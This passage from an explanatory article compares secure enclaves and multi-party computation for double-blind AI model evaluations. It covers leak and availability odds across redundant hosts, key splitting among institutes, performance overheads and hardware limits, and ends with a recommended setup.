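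The table uses the same invented rates as before. An intruder has a 1% chance of getting into any one host's copy, each host has a 5% chance of being unavailable, and all these events are independent.

| Copies | Hosts needed to block | Chance that the weights leak | Chance of no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 3.2 million |

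A second copy prevents most failures. By the fifth, the owners are accepting a considerably higher risk of a leak for reliability they hardly need. If five institutes instead hold shares of the weights, and any three together can read them, the chance of a leak at the same rates is only 1 in 100,000, and the chance of getting no score is 0.12%.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the copies can use chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can later choose which attestation to believe. This gives better evidence that the score is correct, but with three manufacturers, a flaw in any one manufacturer's chips is enough to expose the secrets. Running all the copies on one manufacturer's chips doesn't add this risk, because a flaw in those chips would expose the secrets even if there were only one copy.

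Starting a second copy only if the first one fails would expose the weights less. But the developer would then have to send the weights again, which would restore its veto. To avoid this, it could deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with each host in advance and divide the decryption key among the five institutes with Shamir's scheme, so that any three can rebuild it. The institutes would send their shares of the key only to an enclave with the agreed fingerprints. If the first host switched off its machine, three institutes could start the evaluation on another host's machine without asking the developer. The evaluator could deposit its questions in the same way.

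### Choosing between an enclave and MPC

The table compares one enclave with MPC among five institutes, where three can read the weights and three can block the score.

| | One enclave | MPC among five institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing time | About 5–11% in ordinary use | Hundreds of times or more; Rajore and colleagues measured 232 to 1,461 times with only two parties |
| Largest model so far | About 744 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters with conventional protection |
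| Suitable tests | Almost any, including long answers | Mostly multiple choice and other short answers |
| Whom the owners must trust | The chip makers, the host, the authors of the software and whoever verifies the attestation | At least three of the five institutes, and the authors of the software |
| Who can block after both owners have submitted their secrets | The party that launched the enclave, or the cloud company | Any three institutes |
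| What a breach reveals | All the weights and questions at once | Nothing from one or two institutes, everything from three |

The enclave's low overhead depends on a GPU with the right security features. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had to use ordinary processors and a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202.

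The H100 in the Gemini pilot has room for about 40 billion 16-bit weights. A model with a trillion parameters would fill 25 H100s, and the connections between them would also have to be secure. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that in 2026 Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200s. The run tested speed and feasibility and was not a double-blind evaluation. Even larger models need many machines, and the 2024 trial's organisers warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could then reveal details of the model.

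Pour Demain was interested in tests that look inside a model as it runs, which would be far too slow with MPC. In one comparison, the tool that copies out the model's internal activity for such tests raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds even without an enclave. Using it in an enclave added another 33–38%, instead of the usual 5–7%. Encryption slows the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. An ordinary run keeps this traffic low by replaying a recorded sequence of instructions, but the tool can't work with such a recording, so the processor has to send every instruction separately.

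Of the two methods, only an enclave is realistic today for a leading commercial model, or for almost any test that requires long answers, tools or access to the model's internals. MPC makes more sense for a small model and a short multiple-choice test, when the owners can't agree on a host or when a leak would do so much harm that no single machine should hold the secrets. MPC is also better if the evaluator must be guaranteed a score even if one organisation refuses to cooperate.

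The five institutes could also run MPC with each institute's shares inside an enclave. An intruder would then have to break into three enclaves to read the weights, and a cloud company that hosted three of the institutes could no longer read the weights just by inspecting its servers' memory. This would be as slow as ordinary MPC, or slightly slower if the enclaves add their usual overhead.

If the developer in the example wants to test its flagship model, it should probably use an enclave with an independent host, a second host in reserve and a decryption key divided among the five institutes. The institutes would no longer compute the score, but three of them would still have to agree before anyone could use the deposited weights. The evaluator should bring only questions it could do without if they leaked, since the host might be able to read them.
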